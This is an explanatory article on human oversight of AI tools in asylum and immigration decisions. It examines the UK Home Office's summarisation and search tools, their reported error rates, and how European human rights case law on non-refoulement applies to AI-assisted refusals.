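# Human oversight of AI-assisted official decisions under human rights law

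## Where does AI enter an official decision, and what does human rights law ask of the state?

An administrative decision is a decision by a public body about one person's rights or status, such as granting asylum or stopping a benefit. The official legally responsible for the decision is the decision-maker. Over the past decade, governments have begun to give decision-makers material that an artificial intelligence (AI) system selected, wrote or scored. A decision that a human signs after receiving such material is an AI-assisted decision. In a solely automated decision, no human plays a meaningful part. Human oversight means the arrangements by which people monitor an AI system and can question, correct or override it.

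Asylum is a hard test for such arrangements, because a wrong refusal can return someone to torture. The work is also slow and paper-heavy, and ministries want help with it. The Immigration and Refugee Board of Canada, which decides refugee claims, expects a backlog of about 300,000. The German government (Bundesregierung) cites ever more applications, too few staff and uneven practice in its bill on AI in migration offices, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zum Einsatz künstlicher Intelligenz in der Migrationsverwaltung* (2026). Asylum requests in Germany, however, fell from 213,499 in 2024 to 111,814 in 2025, according to the Asylum Information Database's *Registration of the asylum application*. The German asylum office, the BAMF, still issued 288,320 decisions in the first eleven months of 2025, according to the Bundesregierung's *Ergänzende Informationen zur Asylstatistik für das Jahr 2025* (2026),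 and the bill also covers visas and residence permits.

### An asylum claim from registration to appeal

In a hypothetical case, a man from western Iraq, near the Syrian border, asks for asylum in Germany without a passport. Members of parliament for the party Die Linke, whose questions prompted the government's statistics, put the share of applicants without recognised identity papers at 49.9% in 2024.

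AI can enter an asylum decision as early as registration. Since 2017 the BAMF has used dialect recognition software called DIAS on applicants over 14 whose papers are missing or suspect. According to Juliane Beck's *Where Are You Really From?* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), a member of staff calls an in-house number, and the applicant describes a picture over the phone in his mother tongue for two to three minutes. The software compares the recording with statistical models of Dari, Persian and five Arabic dialect groups and returns percentages, such as 85% Gulf Arabic, 10% Levantine and 5% Maghrebian. The BAMF treats the result as a first indication of whether the applicant's account of his origin is credible, and a mismatch gives the interviewer grounds for closer questions.

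The office puts the recognition rate at "up to 85%". If that is accurate, at least 15 in every hundred samples are classified wrongly, and presumably more for some dialects, since 85% is the maximum. Beck reports that the results of a 2024 outside evaluation were still unpublished as of June 2026. Beck also points out that people from border regions often speak no pure dialect, which would be the Iraqi applicant's problem. The BAMF stresses that humans weigh the report with other evidence, but it could not tell Beck precisely how much weight the report carries.

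After someone files an application, officials must decide who handles it and how soon. Canada's immigration department, IRCC, has used machine learning for this sorting since 2018, according to Digital Watch's *Canada's IRCC sets AI strategy for immigration services*. The Manitoban's *AI use in immigration processing* reports that automated systems have assessed over seven million applications there. Some of the tools described in the Government of Canada's *Uses of technology across the department* only assign visitor applications to officers. IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications* explains that another tool, used for visitor records, approves eligibility in the most routine cases and sends the rest to officers. An officer still does the security and criminal checks and makes the final decision on every application. This comes close to automating a decision,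 but only on eligibility and only in the applicant's favour. The tool does not cover refugee claims, which go to the separate Board.

The department published its first *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026). CIC News' *Canada's immigration department has published its first-ever AI strategy* (2026) quotes its assurance that the tools "do not refuse or recommend refusing any applications". This limits what the tools can do, but an officer who knows that the software did not automatically approve a file may still open it with some suspicion. IRCC seems to have recognized this problem. Its briefing note *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions* describes training officers to understand that a missing automatic approval is no reason to refuse.

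The interview and the country research come next. UK law requires the decision-maker to examine both what the applicant said and the situation in the country he fled, according to *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government*, a legal opinion that the British digital rights group Open Rights Group commissioned from barristers. The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, has built a generative AI tool for each task. Asylum Case Summarisation (ACS) handles interview transcripts, and Asylum Policy Search (APS) handles country information. Canada draws its line elsewhere. In its note, IRCC rules out generative AI "in support of decision-making on client applications", yet lists "generative AI for creating summaries" among the department's uses. Its visitor-record tool also gives the officer case notes, which IRCC describes as a summary of basic application information. It is unclear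 when a summary of an application becomes support for the decision on it.

Then the official must judge whether to believe the applicant. Documents and witnesses are scarce in asylum cases, so the applicant's own testimony carries unusual weight, as Maya Ellen Hertz, William Hamilton Byrne and Thomas Gammeltoft-Hansen stress in Verfassungsblog's *What "Real Risk" Means For AI-Assisted Refugee Status Determination* (2025). States have looked to technology for firmer evidence, from identity checks to lie detection, but in 2023 the German Federal Administrative Court struck down the routine extraction of data from asylum seekers' phones. In July 2025 a UK minister announced that the government would use AI, subject to further testing, to estimate applicants' ages.

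Under the German bill, the BAMF could also have software compare a statement with publicly available personal data online if the statement matters to the outcome and concrete indications raise a well-founded doubt about it. An odd-looking certificate could raise such a doubt, Köver and Biselli (2026) note in *Automatisiert ins Risiko*. The bill excludes biometric data from the comparison and requires staff to assess every result manually. The computer scientist Alexander Steen warned the Bundestag, the German parliament, that the queries themselves could pass sensitive information to third parties, as MiGAZIN's *Künstliche Intelligenz in Asylverfahren* (2026) reports.

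AI could also recommend the outcome or draft the letter that gives reasons for it. The German bill would let authorities train AI systems on personal data from asylum files. The federal government says such a system should learn the conditions for a decision on an asylum claim, which statements satisfy them, how applicants can prove those statements and how to check the proof. Software trained this way could plausibly recommend an outcome. The government says that the responsible staff alone examine and decide claims, and that automated procedures do not shape decisions in any binding way. As of 26 November 2026, the bill was still before the Bundestag.

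Officials at the Bundestag's *Anhörung zum KI-Migrationsverwaltungsgesetz* (2026), a committee hearing on 23 November, welcomed the power to train AI systems. Joscha Rasch of the Hessian interior ministry expects it to bring faster procedures and more uniform decisions. Yana Gospodinova of the Catholic charity Caritas warned that a system which learns mainly from past decisions could repeat their mistakes. MiGAZIN reports that in the first half of 2026, 5,338 people whom the BAMF had refused later received protection, 3,529 through the courts and 1,809 because the office changed its own decision. Not every reversal proves an error, since conditions in a country can change between refusal and appeal. Differences between branch offices are a harder problem for the plan. Die Linke's members of parliament cite a protection rate for Afghans of 60.8% at the Eisenhüttenstadt office, against a national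 average of 93.3%. Differences in the cases may explain some of that gap, but past files do not show which office decided correctly, and a system trained on them inherits the disagreement. Ellen Hertz and colleagues argue more generally that asylum decisions offer no "ground truth" against which to measure a machine.

If the BAMF refuses the Iraqi man, he can go to court. Between January and November 2025, applicants challenged 70.9% of negative decisions (148,780 of 209,824), and court cases took 14.3 months on average, according to the Bundesregierung. Even a judge who uses no AI may read a file that contains a dialect report or relies on a machine-written summary. Software can also help applicants at this stage. Ellen Hertz and colleagues mention an Australian platform, built with generative AI, that helps asylum seekers understand their rights and lodge complaints, and they suggest using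 similar tools to find translation errors in the record.

### What a language model does with a transcript

The Home Office's tools use large language models, a newer kind of program than DIAS. Developers train these models on an enormous quantity of writing to predict the next word or piece of a word, and the training procedure adjusts a model's internal numbers when its prediction is wrong. Developers then train the model further to follow instructions. When it is given an interview transcript and an instruction to summarise it, the model produces a likely continuation of that text, one word or piece of a word at a time.

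The method works as well as it does because likely text is very often correct. But producing a likely sentence does not involve checking it against the transcript. Unless developers add such a check, the model can produce a false statement that would fit many asylum interviews but not this one, as fluently as a true one. Such false content is usually called hallucination. Ellen Hertz and colleagues add that developers generally build these models to risk hallucination rather than indicate uncertainty.

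A summary can also fail by omitting something important. Every summary leaves things out, even one written by a careful human, but a model selects details according to patterns from its training, and a detail in an asylum claim may matter precisely because it is unusual. Suppose the Iraqi man says that militiamen came to his house twice, and that the second time, the day after his brother's arrest, they asked for him by name. A summary might read, "Militiamen visited the family home." That sentence is accurate, but it omits the evidence that they wanted him in particular. If the summary added that they threatened to kill him, which he never said, that would be a hallucination. It could also harm him if an official later wrongly concluded that he had changed his account.

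An index would instead point the official to answers 31 and 58 of the transcript, where the man speaks about the militia. If it misses answer 58, an official who relies on it will miss that answer too. But the text it returns is source material, here the man's own words. Open Rights Group's barristers put great weight on this difference, because both Home Office tools "create new text for the Decision-Maker to consider". Many products combine the two methods, with a search step that finds passages and a language model that writes an answer from them. Officials can then check the answer against the passages if they open the links to them.

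### What human rights law asks

Article 3 of the European Convention on Human Rights bans torture and inhuman or degrading treatment or punishment. This right is absolute, so a state cannot justify a breach on grounds of security, cost, emergency or any other public interest. A state may limit the right to privacy, which is a qualified right, if it has a good enough reason and uses lawful and proportionate means.

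The ban covers more than the conduct of a state's own officials. A state also may not send people to a country where they face persecution, torture or inhuman treatment, a rule known as non-refoulement. The UK Supreme Court traced this rule to Article 3 and to Article 33 of the 1951 Refugee Convention, among other sources, in *R (on the application of AAA (Syria) and others)* (2023), which found the government's plan to send asylum seekers to Rwanda unlawful. The rule also forbids sending people to a third country that would send them on to a country where they face such treatment.

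The test under Article 3 is whether there are substantial grounds for believing that removal would expose the person to a real risk of such treatment. A real risk can be well below an even chance, so an official who thinks the Iraqi man would probably be safe at home must still decide whether he faces a real risk of torture. Ellen Hertz and colleagues doubt that current language models are suited to this kind of question. They think AI can identify risks across large datasets but is much worse at judging whether the risk to one person meets a low threshold.

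Other instruments contain parallel bans:

- The UN Convention against Torture, in Article 3, forbids removal where there are substantial grounds for believing that the person would be in danger of torture.
- The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, in Article 7, bans torture and cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment, and the UN Human Rights Committee reads this as a bar on removal to a real risk of either.
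- The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights repeats the Convention's ban in its Article 4 and, in Article 19, forbids removal to a serious risk of the death penalty, torture or other inhuman or degrading treatment.

These bans create two kinds of duty. Under the substantive duty, the state must not expose the person to the harm. Under the procedural duty, it must examine the risk properly before removal, and the European Court of Human Rights requires that assessment to be rigorous. An official who ignored half the Iraqi man's evidence would have examined the risk badly even if, by luck, nobody harmed the man after his return. The two duties are closely connected. In the Rwanda case, the UK Supreme Court held that judges must consider how the receiving country's asylum system works in practice, because a person whose claim wrongly fails there may end up back in the country he fled.

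Arguments about AI in asylum often conflate three questions. The first is whether using the tool engages a right at all. For Article 3 to apply, the tool must bear closely enough on the person's exposure to harm or on the examination of that risk. The second is whether the official or, in substance, the machine made the decision, since data protection law has special rules for solely automated decisions. The third is whether there were adequate safeguards to stop an error from harming someone, such as source checks, audits, notice to the applicant and appeal.

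The German debate mixes the question of who decides with the question of safeguards. The government's assurance that staff keep the decision addresses the first. Eric Töpfer of the German Institute for Human Rights raised the second when he objected, as Nicolaus (2026) reports in *KI in Asylverfahren*, that the bill bans discriminatory algorithms without fixing how to measure discrimination or who should check for it. The government and Töpfer could both be right. A BAMF official might read the Iraqi man's whole file and decide for herself to refuse him, but with a dialect report in front of her from a tool that nobody had tested on speakers from the border.

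## What do the UK's asylum AI tools do, and how often are they wrong?

Home Office specialists have checked 203 of the interview summaries that ACS produced after its rollout in April 2026 and failed 45 (22%), according to Sam Illingworth's *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (2026). This is the best available evidence on how often ACS makes mistakes in ordinary use, but the sample is small and it is unclear how the specialists chose it. There is no comparable public figure for APS, the tool that searches country information.

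### How the two tools work

ACS sends the transcript of an asylum interview, which can run to 50 pages or more, to a large language model with a prompt, a standing instruction for what to write. The model produces a short summary, which the decision-maker receives as a separate document. The Home Office intends the summary to help decision-makers quickly understand a case or refresh their memory of it.

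The second use is probably common. *An inspection of asylum casework* (2026), by John Tuckett, the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, draws on a survey of Home Office staff. In it, 73% of decision-makers said their unit always or often follows an "interview-decide" model. Presumably this means that the same official questions the applicant and decides the claim. An official who conducted the interview may remember enough to notice a mistake in the summary. But decision-makers were leaving at a rate of 42.2% a year between April 2024 and May 2025, so some files must pass to people who never met the applicant.

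The Home Office has publicly called the model only "a Large Language Model". Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published in October 2026 after a six-month investigation, identifies it as OpenAI's GPT-4o, running on Microsoft's Azure cloud service. The Home Office has refused to disclose the prompts, so outsiders cannot know which details ACS is supposed to keep. A prompt for every date, place and named person will produce a very different summary from a prompt for one paragraph on the basis of the claim.

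In the pilot version, the summaries gave no references to the transcript. According to the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), the designers left them out on purpose to keep the tool technically simple, and could reconsider later. If a summary contained an invented death threat, as in the Iraqi man's example, an official with a reference could check the relevant answer, but without one she would have to read the whole transcript to be sure there was no threat. Some pilot users complained that they saved less time because the references were missing. The evaluation describes only the pilot version, though Illingworth relies on it and writes as though caseworkers still cannot trace an error to its place in the transcript.

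APS works like a chat assistant. An official types a question, such as whether militias in western Iraq target the brothers of men they have arrested, and the tool finds relevant Home Office documents and writes an answer from them, with references. Most of these documents are Country Policy and Information Notes (CPINs), which describe conditions in a country and how to treat claims from it. CPINs already summarise outside reports, so an APS answer drawn from one is a summary of a summary. In the pilot, APS also covered the Home Office's responses to individual requests for country information.

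The Home Office says both tools are designed so that a decision-maker "cannot" use them alone to decide a claim, and that APS users need to open the full country document. These restrictions seem to be rules for staff, because the evaluation describes no technical control that would stop an official from writing a decision without opening the transcript.

APS had reached all decision-making units by July 2025, but when the inspector's survey closed that August, 95 of 252 decision-makers had used it and 142 had used no AI tool. Tuckett judged APS's effectiveness and reliability "varied". ACS became operational on 27 April 2026, according to *Asylum* (2026), a written answer to Parliament by Alex Norris, then the minister responsible for asylum.

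His survey also asked whether the AI tools staff had used gave accurate and relevant information. Seventy-two respondents agreed, 21 disagreed and 45 did neither. These answers are weak evidence about APS because the question covered all the tools together. Also, only 110 people had used any AI tool, so at least 28 of the 138 who answered had never used one.

Staff should not have been using some of the other tools. Inspectors found that officials had misused Microsoft's Copilot and ChatGPT in asylum interviews and decision letters, and managers told the inspectors they had dealt with these cases. In July 2026 a judge accused the Home Office of citing an "AI hallucinated" document when it refused a Moroccan woman and her child. The magazine WIRED reported the case without saying whether ACS or APS was involved, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK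 Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026).

### What the 2024 pilots measured

The Home Office tried each tool in two decision-making units, which it picked because they were available. Some officials used the tool, and a comparison group worked without it.

| | ACS | APS |
|---|---|---|
| Dates in 2024 | May–June and September–October | October–December |
| Officials with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
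| Officials without it | 15, then 15 | 30 |
| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
| Survey responses | 26 of 60, then 6 of 45 | 39 of 50 |
| Follow-up interviews | 11 | 10 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |

The time savings are based on participants' own logs. ACS saved 23 minutes, or 32%, on reviewing a transcript, which implies that a review took about 72 minutes without the tool and 49 with it. This raises the question of how closely officials still read the original. APS saved about 12 minutes before the interview and 25 while writing the decision.

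The Home Office discarded its second survey of ACS users because so few answered, which leaves 26 responses from the first phase. The evaluation found that 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries, which works out to six people. By the same calculation, 17 wanted to keep using the tool, 20 found that it helped them understand a case quickly, and 11 thought it gave the right amount of information. APS had a better response rate. Of those who answered, 79% were confident that it represented the CPIN accurately, and about 5%, or two people, were not. Users reported that APS gave enough information and references for 82% of their queries. These surveys don't measure accuracy directly, since a confident user may have missed errors.

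The Home Office concluded that neither tool had affected the quality of decisions. It based this on a dip sample, in which reviewers assessed some decisions from each group and recorded the results in a quality assurance system called Calibre. They upheld a similar proportion in both groups and traced none of the failures in the ACS pilot to the tool.

The evaluation does not give the size of the dip sample, but the pilot logged too few cases to reliably detect a small change in decision quality. According to the inspector, 51% of sampled decisions across the main asylum units were satisfactory in the year to March 2025. If the pilot units were similar, even checking all 334 ACS cases and all 95 comparison cases would have left a margin of error of about 11 percentage points on the difference between the two groups. The check could easily have missed the effect of a tool that made one decision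 in twenty worse.

Calibre's records also have problems. Tuckett calculated from them that 54% of decisions in the year to October 2025 were satisfactory, while the Home Office arrived at 62%, and nobody could reconcile the two figures. That period began as the pilots were ending, so the mismatch does not prove that the dip sample was wrong, but it is a reason not to rely on small differences or similarities in Calibre scores.

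The most serious limit on the finding about quality is that officials in the ACS pilot used only summaries that technical specialists had approved. The specialists reviewed every summary before use and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or had missing information, and officials handled those cases in the usual way. The finding therefore does not show what happens when an official receives a faulty summary, which is the situation that most needed testing. Even the six users who had doubts had them about summaries that had passed this review.

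The Home Office does not seem to have kept this screen after the rollout. In April 2026 an MP asked what the department was doing to stop caseworkers receiving inaccurate or incomplete summaries. Norris replied that decision-makers must read all the evidence before deciding, that quality checks assess whether they considered every document, and that feedback arrangements for ACS were "being set out". He did not mention any review of summaries before use.

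The evaluation openly acknowledges most of this. It warns that the units may not have been representative, that participants reported their own data and that the numbers were too small to test properly whether effects differed between groups. It recommends fixing the known limitations before a full rollout, monitoring the tools closely at first and evaluating them fully after deployment. Norris added that the Cabinet Office's Evaluation Taskforce had reviewed and agreed the methods.

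### The 203 checked summaries

Most of the public information about ACS since the rollout comes from Open Rights Group's investigation. It drew on ten freedom of information requests, two ministerial letters, and eleven parliamentary questions from Labour MP Bell Ribeiro-Addy and Green MP Carla Denyer. The Home Office refused five of the freedom of information requests because of the cost of answering them.

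Of the 203 summaries that specialists checked, 139 passed and 45 failed. If the specialists picked the summaries at random, the failure rate across all summaries is probably between 17% and 28%. That range would be unreliable if they picked difficult cases or took summaries from only a few units.

It is unclear what happened to the other 19 summaries. Illingworth explains that summaries go to a second review if they fail or a specialist flags them, so these 19 may have been flagged without failing. But the second review covered only 56 summaries. If it included all 45 failures, it could have included only 11 of the 19, which leaves eight unexplained. Those eight may have been awaiting review when the Home Office compiled its answer. If all 19 had failed, the failure rate would be 32%.

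In the second review, 30 of the 56 summaries failed. A specialist had already found fault with all 56, so this share can't be compared directly with the first review's 22%. If anything, the result is mildly reassuring about the 22%, because if all 45 original failures were reviewed again, at least 15 of them passed. Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* quotes the group as giving both the 22% figure and a figure of 15%, which is 30 out of 203. If the second review was more careful, 15% may be the better estimate, though it would miss any faulty summaries among the 139 that passed the first review. The group noted that the exact procedure for deciding what counts as a failure was unclear.

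Illingworth found in a Home Office reply from September 2026 that specialists score each summary on a form with five criteria. A summary fails if they judge it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or if it scores 2 or below for factual consistency with the interview. Specialists also score relevance, which covers whether the summary left out the most important facts, but a low relevance score cannot by itself fail a summary.

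This is a strange choice for an asylum claim. The Iraqi man's summary, "Militiamen visited the family home", omits that they asked for him by name. It could still pass both tests, because it is consistent with what he said and tells the reader that the claim involves militias. A strict specialist could fail it on relevance because a summary without the central fact does not orient the reader, so Illingworth slightly overstates the point when he writes that relevance "cannot fail a summary". It is unknown whether specialists do this in practice. If they often do not, the 22% understates the share of summaries that could mislead an official.

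These criteria also make the 22% hard to compare with the pilot's 9%. Open Rights Group is right that the new rates are significantly higher, and chance is unlikely to explain the difference, since 9% is well below the 17 to 28% range. But the two sets of reviewers applied different tests. The newer test is more lenient on omissions, because missing information was enough to remove a summary in the pilot, and stricter on usefulness, because a summary that is accurate but useless now fails. The pilot reviewers also checked every summary from two units, while the later ones took a sample from a national rollout, with different staff and probably more varied cases. The model or the prompts may also have changed in between. The figures therefore don't establish that ACS got worse, though they make it hard to keep citing 9% as its error rate.

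Open Rights Group also states that specialists checked 0.3% of the summaries generated between April and July. That percentage is an estimate, because the Home Office has not disclosed how many summaries ACS produced. Illingworth multiplies the Home Office's average of 17,515 cases a month by four to get about 70,000. But ACS went live on 27 April, so the period was closer to three months, which gives about 52,500 cases and a share of 0.4%. The number of summaries could also be lower than the number of cases, because a case handled in a given month does not necessarily produce a new summary. If the true total were 10,000, the specialists would have checked 2%, which is the Home Office's routine sampling target for asylum decisions.

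A random sample of 203 summaries gives about as good an estimate of the error rate among 70,000 summaries as among 10,000, but the share checked matters a great deal for protecting applicants. If 22% of 10,000 summaries were faulty, the specialists would have found 45 of the 2,200 faulty ones. Checks on this scale can show managers that a tool has a problem, but they cannot keep bad summaries away from officials as the pilot's screening did.

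### What the Home Office says, and what comes next

According to Bot Mutiny, a Home Office spokesperson told WIRED that trained caseworkers make asylum decisions, that the tools only help them navigate interview records and policy information, and that staff cannot use the tools in isolation. The department says it regularly monitors the tools' performance, and it also points to staff training. According to Norris, all staff had to complete a general AI course in 2025, and caseworkers received comprehensive training on APS before it went live, but there is no standard operating procedure for using it.

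This is a fair reply to anyone who reads the 22% as a rate of wrong decisions. A faulty summary harms an applicant only if the official relies on it, and an official who reads the whole transcript carefully may notice that the summary doesn't match it. The reply would be stronger if the Home Office had tested whether officials notice errors in unscreened summaries.

The department monitors its tools less closely than its statement suggests, particularly APS. In April 2026 Norris told Parliament that specialists and the department's country information team were still testing APS. By August his successor, Anna Turley, had confirmed that this testing had stopped, and Electronic Immigration Network reports that APS has no ongoing quality control equivalent to the sampling of ACS summaries. An error in an APS answer could affect more than one case because many officials ask about the same countries.

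Open Rights Group also reports finding "no quality assurance" for ACS summaries. If taken literally, this contradicts its own account of the 203 checks. It is more accurate as a description of the routine quality checks on asylum casework. According to Illingworth, these examine whether an official considered all the evidence and do not cover the summary itself. Apart from the sampling, bad summaries are found mainly when caseworkers report them to a dedicated inbox, which received seven reports in four months. Illingworth rightly treats this number as better evidence of how well the inbox works than of how good the summaries are. Specialists failed 45 of the 203 sampled summaries, so caseworkers across the country must have either missed many faulty summaries or seen no reason to report them.

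The group's doubts about efficiency are less persuasive. It calculates that the Home Office has made about 42% fewer initial decisions per month since April 2026 than in the same period of 2025, and that the average time from interview to decision has grown by 29%. But according to WIRED, the number of people waiting for an initial decision halved in the year to June 2026, so there were fewer cases to decide. The tool also went live only at the end of April, and these totals cannot isolate its effect. They do show that the saving of about an hour per case suggested by the pilots has not yet made the system visibly faster.

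Outsiders have struggled to get more information. In June 2026 the Information Commissioner ruled in *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026) that the department could withhold further material about the pilot evaluation, partly because it concerned the formulation of policy and partly because it had been provided in confidence. The Commissioner is now investigating a separate refusal to tell Open Rights Group how staff use the tools and what training they received. The Home Office does not plan an independent audit because the tools are "still in early deployment and iteration". That reason is weak, since every asylum caseworker now has access to both tools. Open Rights Group wants the department to suspend them and commission an independent audit. Applicants are in no position to ask for one because the Home Office does not tell them about the tools.

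An inspection of the tools is possible, but nobody had confirmed one as of late October 2026. WIRED reported that the borders inspector had asked Open Rights Group for more information while drawing up next year's inspection topics. The inspectorate said it was aware of concerns about them but could not confirm any topic before publishing its priorities. Tuckett's earlier inspection provides limited evidence about ACS because it ended in December 2025 and only six of the 252 decision-makers it surveyed had used the tool.

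The Home Office has also committed to publishing updated evaluations of the rollout. These could resolve much of the current uncertainty if they included the total number of summaries, how specialists chose the sample, and the scores for relevance. They may also have to cover a different model, because OpenAI told WIRED that it will retire GPT-4 in January 2027. If that includes the version behind ACS and APS, the Home Office will have to move both tools to a newer and probably more capable model, and the 9% and 22% figures will no longer apply to the tools caseworkers use.

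## Can the use of AI breach the ban on inhuman treatment?

The use of AI can probably breach the ban on inhuman treatment in Article 3, although no court or UN committee is known to have ruled on the question. A breach could occur if an official relies on an AI tool's bad summary of an asylum interview, misses a reason why the applicant needs protection and refuses him, and the state then sends him back. The bad summary alone does not breach Article 3. Lawyers have to build the argument from judgments about human officials, mostly by the European Court of Human Rights. Those judgments support the argument well for some mistakes and poorly for others.

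### Why removal can breach Article 3

The Strasbourg court first applied Article 3 to removal in *Soering v. the United Kingdom* (1989), although the article's text does not mention it. The UK was about to extradite a German man to Virginia on murder charges, and a death sentence there would have meant years on death row. The court held that the UK would breach Article 3 by extraditing him, even though US authorities would run the prison.

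In *Chahal v. the United Kingdom* (1996), the UK wanted to deport a Sikh separatist to India because it considered him a threat to national security. The European Court of Human Rights refused to weigh that threat against the risk he would face there. In *Ilias and Ahmed v. Hungary* (2019), the court acknowledged that very large numbers of people were arriving at Hungary's border in 2015 but still required an adequate examination of the risk. The Home Office therefore could not justify a careless examination by pointing to its backlog, or to the 23 minutes per case that ACS saved in the pilot.

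The same judgment allows the form of the examination to vary with the seriousness of the claim and the evidence for it. A government can therefore use quicker procedures, and presumably AI tools, for weak claims, but an official often has to read the evidence before she knows that a claim is weak.

In *M.S.S. v. Belgium and Greece* (2011), Belgium had sent an Afghan asylum seeker back to Greece, the EU country responsible for his claim, assuming that Greece would deal with it properly. Reports of serious failings in the Greek asylum system were already public, and the court found Belgium in breach. By analogy, a ministry could not simply assume that its summarisation tool works, particularly after its own specialists marked 22% of a sample as failing. The analogy is imperfect because Belgian officials had no control over the Greek system, whereas a Home Office official can read the transcript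 herself.

### Who must find the facts?

In *F.G. v. Sweden* (2016), the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights, which hears the court's most important cases, set out what asylum applicants must raise themselves and what the state must examine unprompted. An Iranian man had asked for asylum as an opponent of the regime. At his interview he handed over a pastor's letter confirming his baptism, but he did not want to rely on his conversion to Christianity, which he considered private. The Swedish authorities therefore never thoroughly examined what might happen to him in Iran as a convert.

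The judges accepted Sweden's assessment of the applicant's political activities, and that a state need not discover a personal ground for asylum that an applicant deliberately withholds. But once officials know of facts that could expose someone to ill-treatment, they must assess the risk on their own initiative, whatever the applicant argues. The duty covers "all the information brought to their attention". Sweden would breach Article 3, and the right to life in Article 2, if it returned the applicant without a fresh assessment of his conversion.

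This is probably the best support for the claim that an AI tool's omission can lead to a breach. Suppose the Iraqi man from the earlier examples told a Home Office interviewer that the militiamen had asked for him by name. If the summary leaves this out and the official decides from the summary, the Home Office has failed to assess information it has held since the interview. It could not fairly blame the applicant for not repeating it.

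*F.G.* also requires states to look into well-known general dangers on their own initiative when information about them is easy to find. An official who asks APS about militias in western Iraq is carrying out part of this duty, so an incomplete answer could matter even if the applicant submitted no country reports.

The Grand Chamber applied similar principles to an Iraqi family in *J.K. and Others v. Sweden* (2016). The father had worked with American companies in Baghdad. The Swedish authorities accepted that al-Qaeda had attacked and threatened the family until 2008, but doubted his account of later threats, partly because he had not mentioned a 2011 incident in three interviews. According to the judgment, the applicant and the authorities share the duty to establish the facts. Officials must often give an applicant the benefit of the doubt because he may have fled without documents, but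 he must explain any serious discrepancy in his account.

An AI summary could create such a discrepancy by including a statement the applicant never made, and he might have to explain it without knowing where it came from. An omission could do similar damage, because an official might think the applicant made up the missing incident later.

*J.K.* also requires decision-makers to consider whether country reports are independent, reliable and objective, and whether other sources support them. An APS answer that blended a UN report with an anonymous interview could make this assessment difficult. The references in APS answers would help only partly, because they lead mainly to CPINs and not to the original reports.

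### Can a poor examination be a breach in itself?

*Ilias and Ahmed* is the clearest authority for this. Hungary had declared Serbia a safe country in July 2015 and refused to examine the asylum claims of two men from Bangladesh who had come through Serbia. It then made them cross back into Serbia without any agreement with the Serbian authorities. The European Court of Human Rights found that Hungary had too little basis for presuming that Serbia was safe. Hungarian officials and judges had mentioned a report by UNHCR, the UN refugee agency, only in passing and had not seriously addressed its warning that Serbia might send people on without hearing their claims.

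The Grand Chamber found a breach of Article 3 without deciding whether the men would have been in danger in Bangladesh. It added that even if they were later found to have been safe, this could not excuse Hungary's failure to examine the risk. Otherwise a state could remove people first and hope that the facts later justified it.

This principle would be very useful to an applicant challenging an AI-assisted decision, because he would not have to prove that he faced torture. But the judgment limits its reasoning to people whom a state sends to a third country without examining the substance of their claims. Hungary had made no finding about Bangladesh. The Home Office normally examines an applicant's fear of return, even if it does so badly with the help of an AI summary, so *Ilias and Ahmed* does not directly cover its use of ACS.

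*F.G.* partly fills this gap, because it concerned return to the applicant's own country and a claim that Sweden had examined twice. The Grand Chamber found that returning him to Iran without assessing his conversion would be a breach, although it did not find that he would face a real risk there. A poor examination can therefore be enough for a breach, at least when officials overlook an entire reason for protection. It is much less certain that overlooking one detail within a reason they did examine would be enough.

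Smaller faults probably do not breach the ban. In *Ilias and Ahmed*, the court gave little weight to the applicants' complaints about short time limits and technical shortcomings because they had lawyers, an interpreter and a chance to argue their case. A wrong date in an AI summary would presumably also carry little weight if it had no effect.

### How closely does the court check national reasoning?

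The European Court of Human Rights' *D.M. v. Sweden* (2026) is a recent example, though it did not involve AI. The UK Human Rights Blog calls it the court's first judgment of its type since the Taliban took power in 2021. The applicant, an Afghan from the Hazara minority, had lived in Sweden since 2015. He said he had converted to Christianity, and his ethnicity and Western way of life would also put him in danger.

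In 2023 the Swedish Migration Agency and a migration court both concluded that neither Afghans in general nor Hazaras in particular needed protection. The agency listed two EU reports, with page numbers, at the start of its decision but did not analyse them in reaching these conclusions. The migration court cited no specific country report. The European Court of Human Rights said it could not be satisfied from this reasoning alone that the assessments were adequate and sufficiently supported, so it examined the evidence itself.

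The judges based their decision on the combination of this man's circumstances, and did not find that every removal to Afghanistan, or every removal of a Hazara, would breach Article 3. He came from Mazar-e Sharif, where armed groups had attacked Hazaras, and had spent ten years in Sweden. He had been to church, had stopped performing Muslim rituals and spoke his own language with a slight Swedish accent. The judges found no sign that the Swedish authorities had considered these factors together when they assessed the risk, and concluded that the combination created a real risk of ill-treatment.

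An AI tool could encourage the same mistake without stating anything false. A summary with one line on the applicant's ethnicity and another on his religion might include every relevant fact, yet lead an official to consider each line separately. The Home Office has not disclosed its prompts, so it is unclear whether ACS arranges its summaries this way.

APS could have a similar problem, because officials ask it one question at a time. The judgment quotes an August 2025 CPIN on Afghanistan, which says that Hazaras in general are likely to face a real risk of persecution but lists "westernised" people among those unlikely to be at risk. A Hazara like D.M. would probably have received protection in the UK on ethnicity alone. Someone from another minority might be refused if an official looked up his ethnicity and his Western habits separately and found that neither was sufficient.

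The same CPIN warns that there may be little evidence of the Taliban targeting people returned from the West because Western countries have hardly returned anyone. A summary that left out this caveat would make the lack of evidence look like evidence of safety. The judges noted that UNHCR had warned against drawing conclusions from missing information about Afghanistan.

Part of the reasoning in *D.M.* also favours governments. The judges required an assessment of how the Taliban and other Afghans would perceive the man, but they accepted Sweden's finding that his conversion was not genuine because national officials had seen and heard him, in five interviews by the agency's count. An official who interviewed the applicant can claim the same advantage even if she later refreshes her memory with a summary. The claim is weaker for an official who never met the applicant and knows his testimony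 mainly through ACS.

The judgment does not establish that poor reasoning alone breaches Article 3. The applicant had asked the court, as an alternative, to find that the national proceedings themselves breached it. The judges did not rule on this separately because they had already found that his removal would expose him to a real risk.

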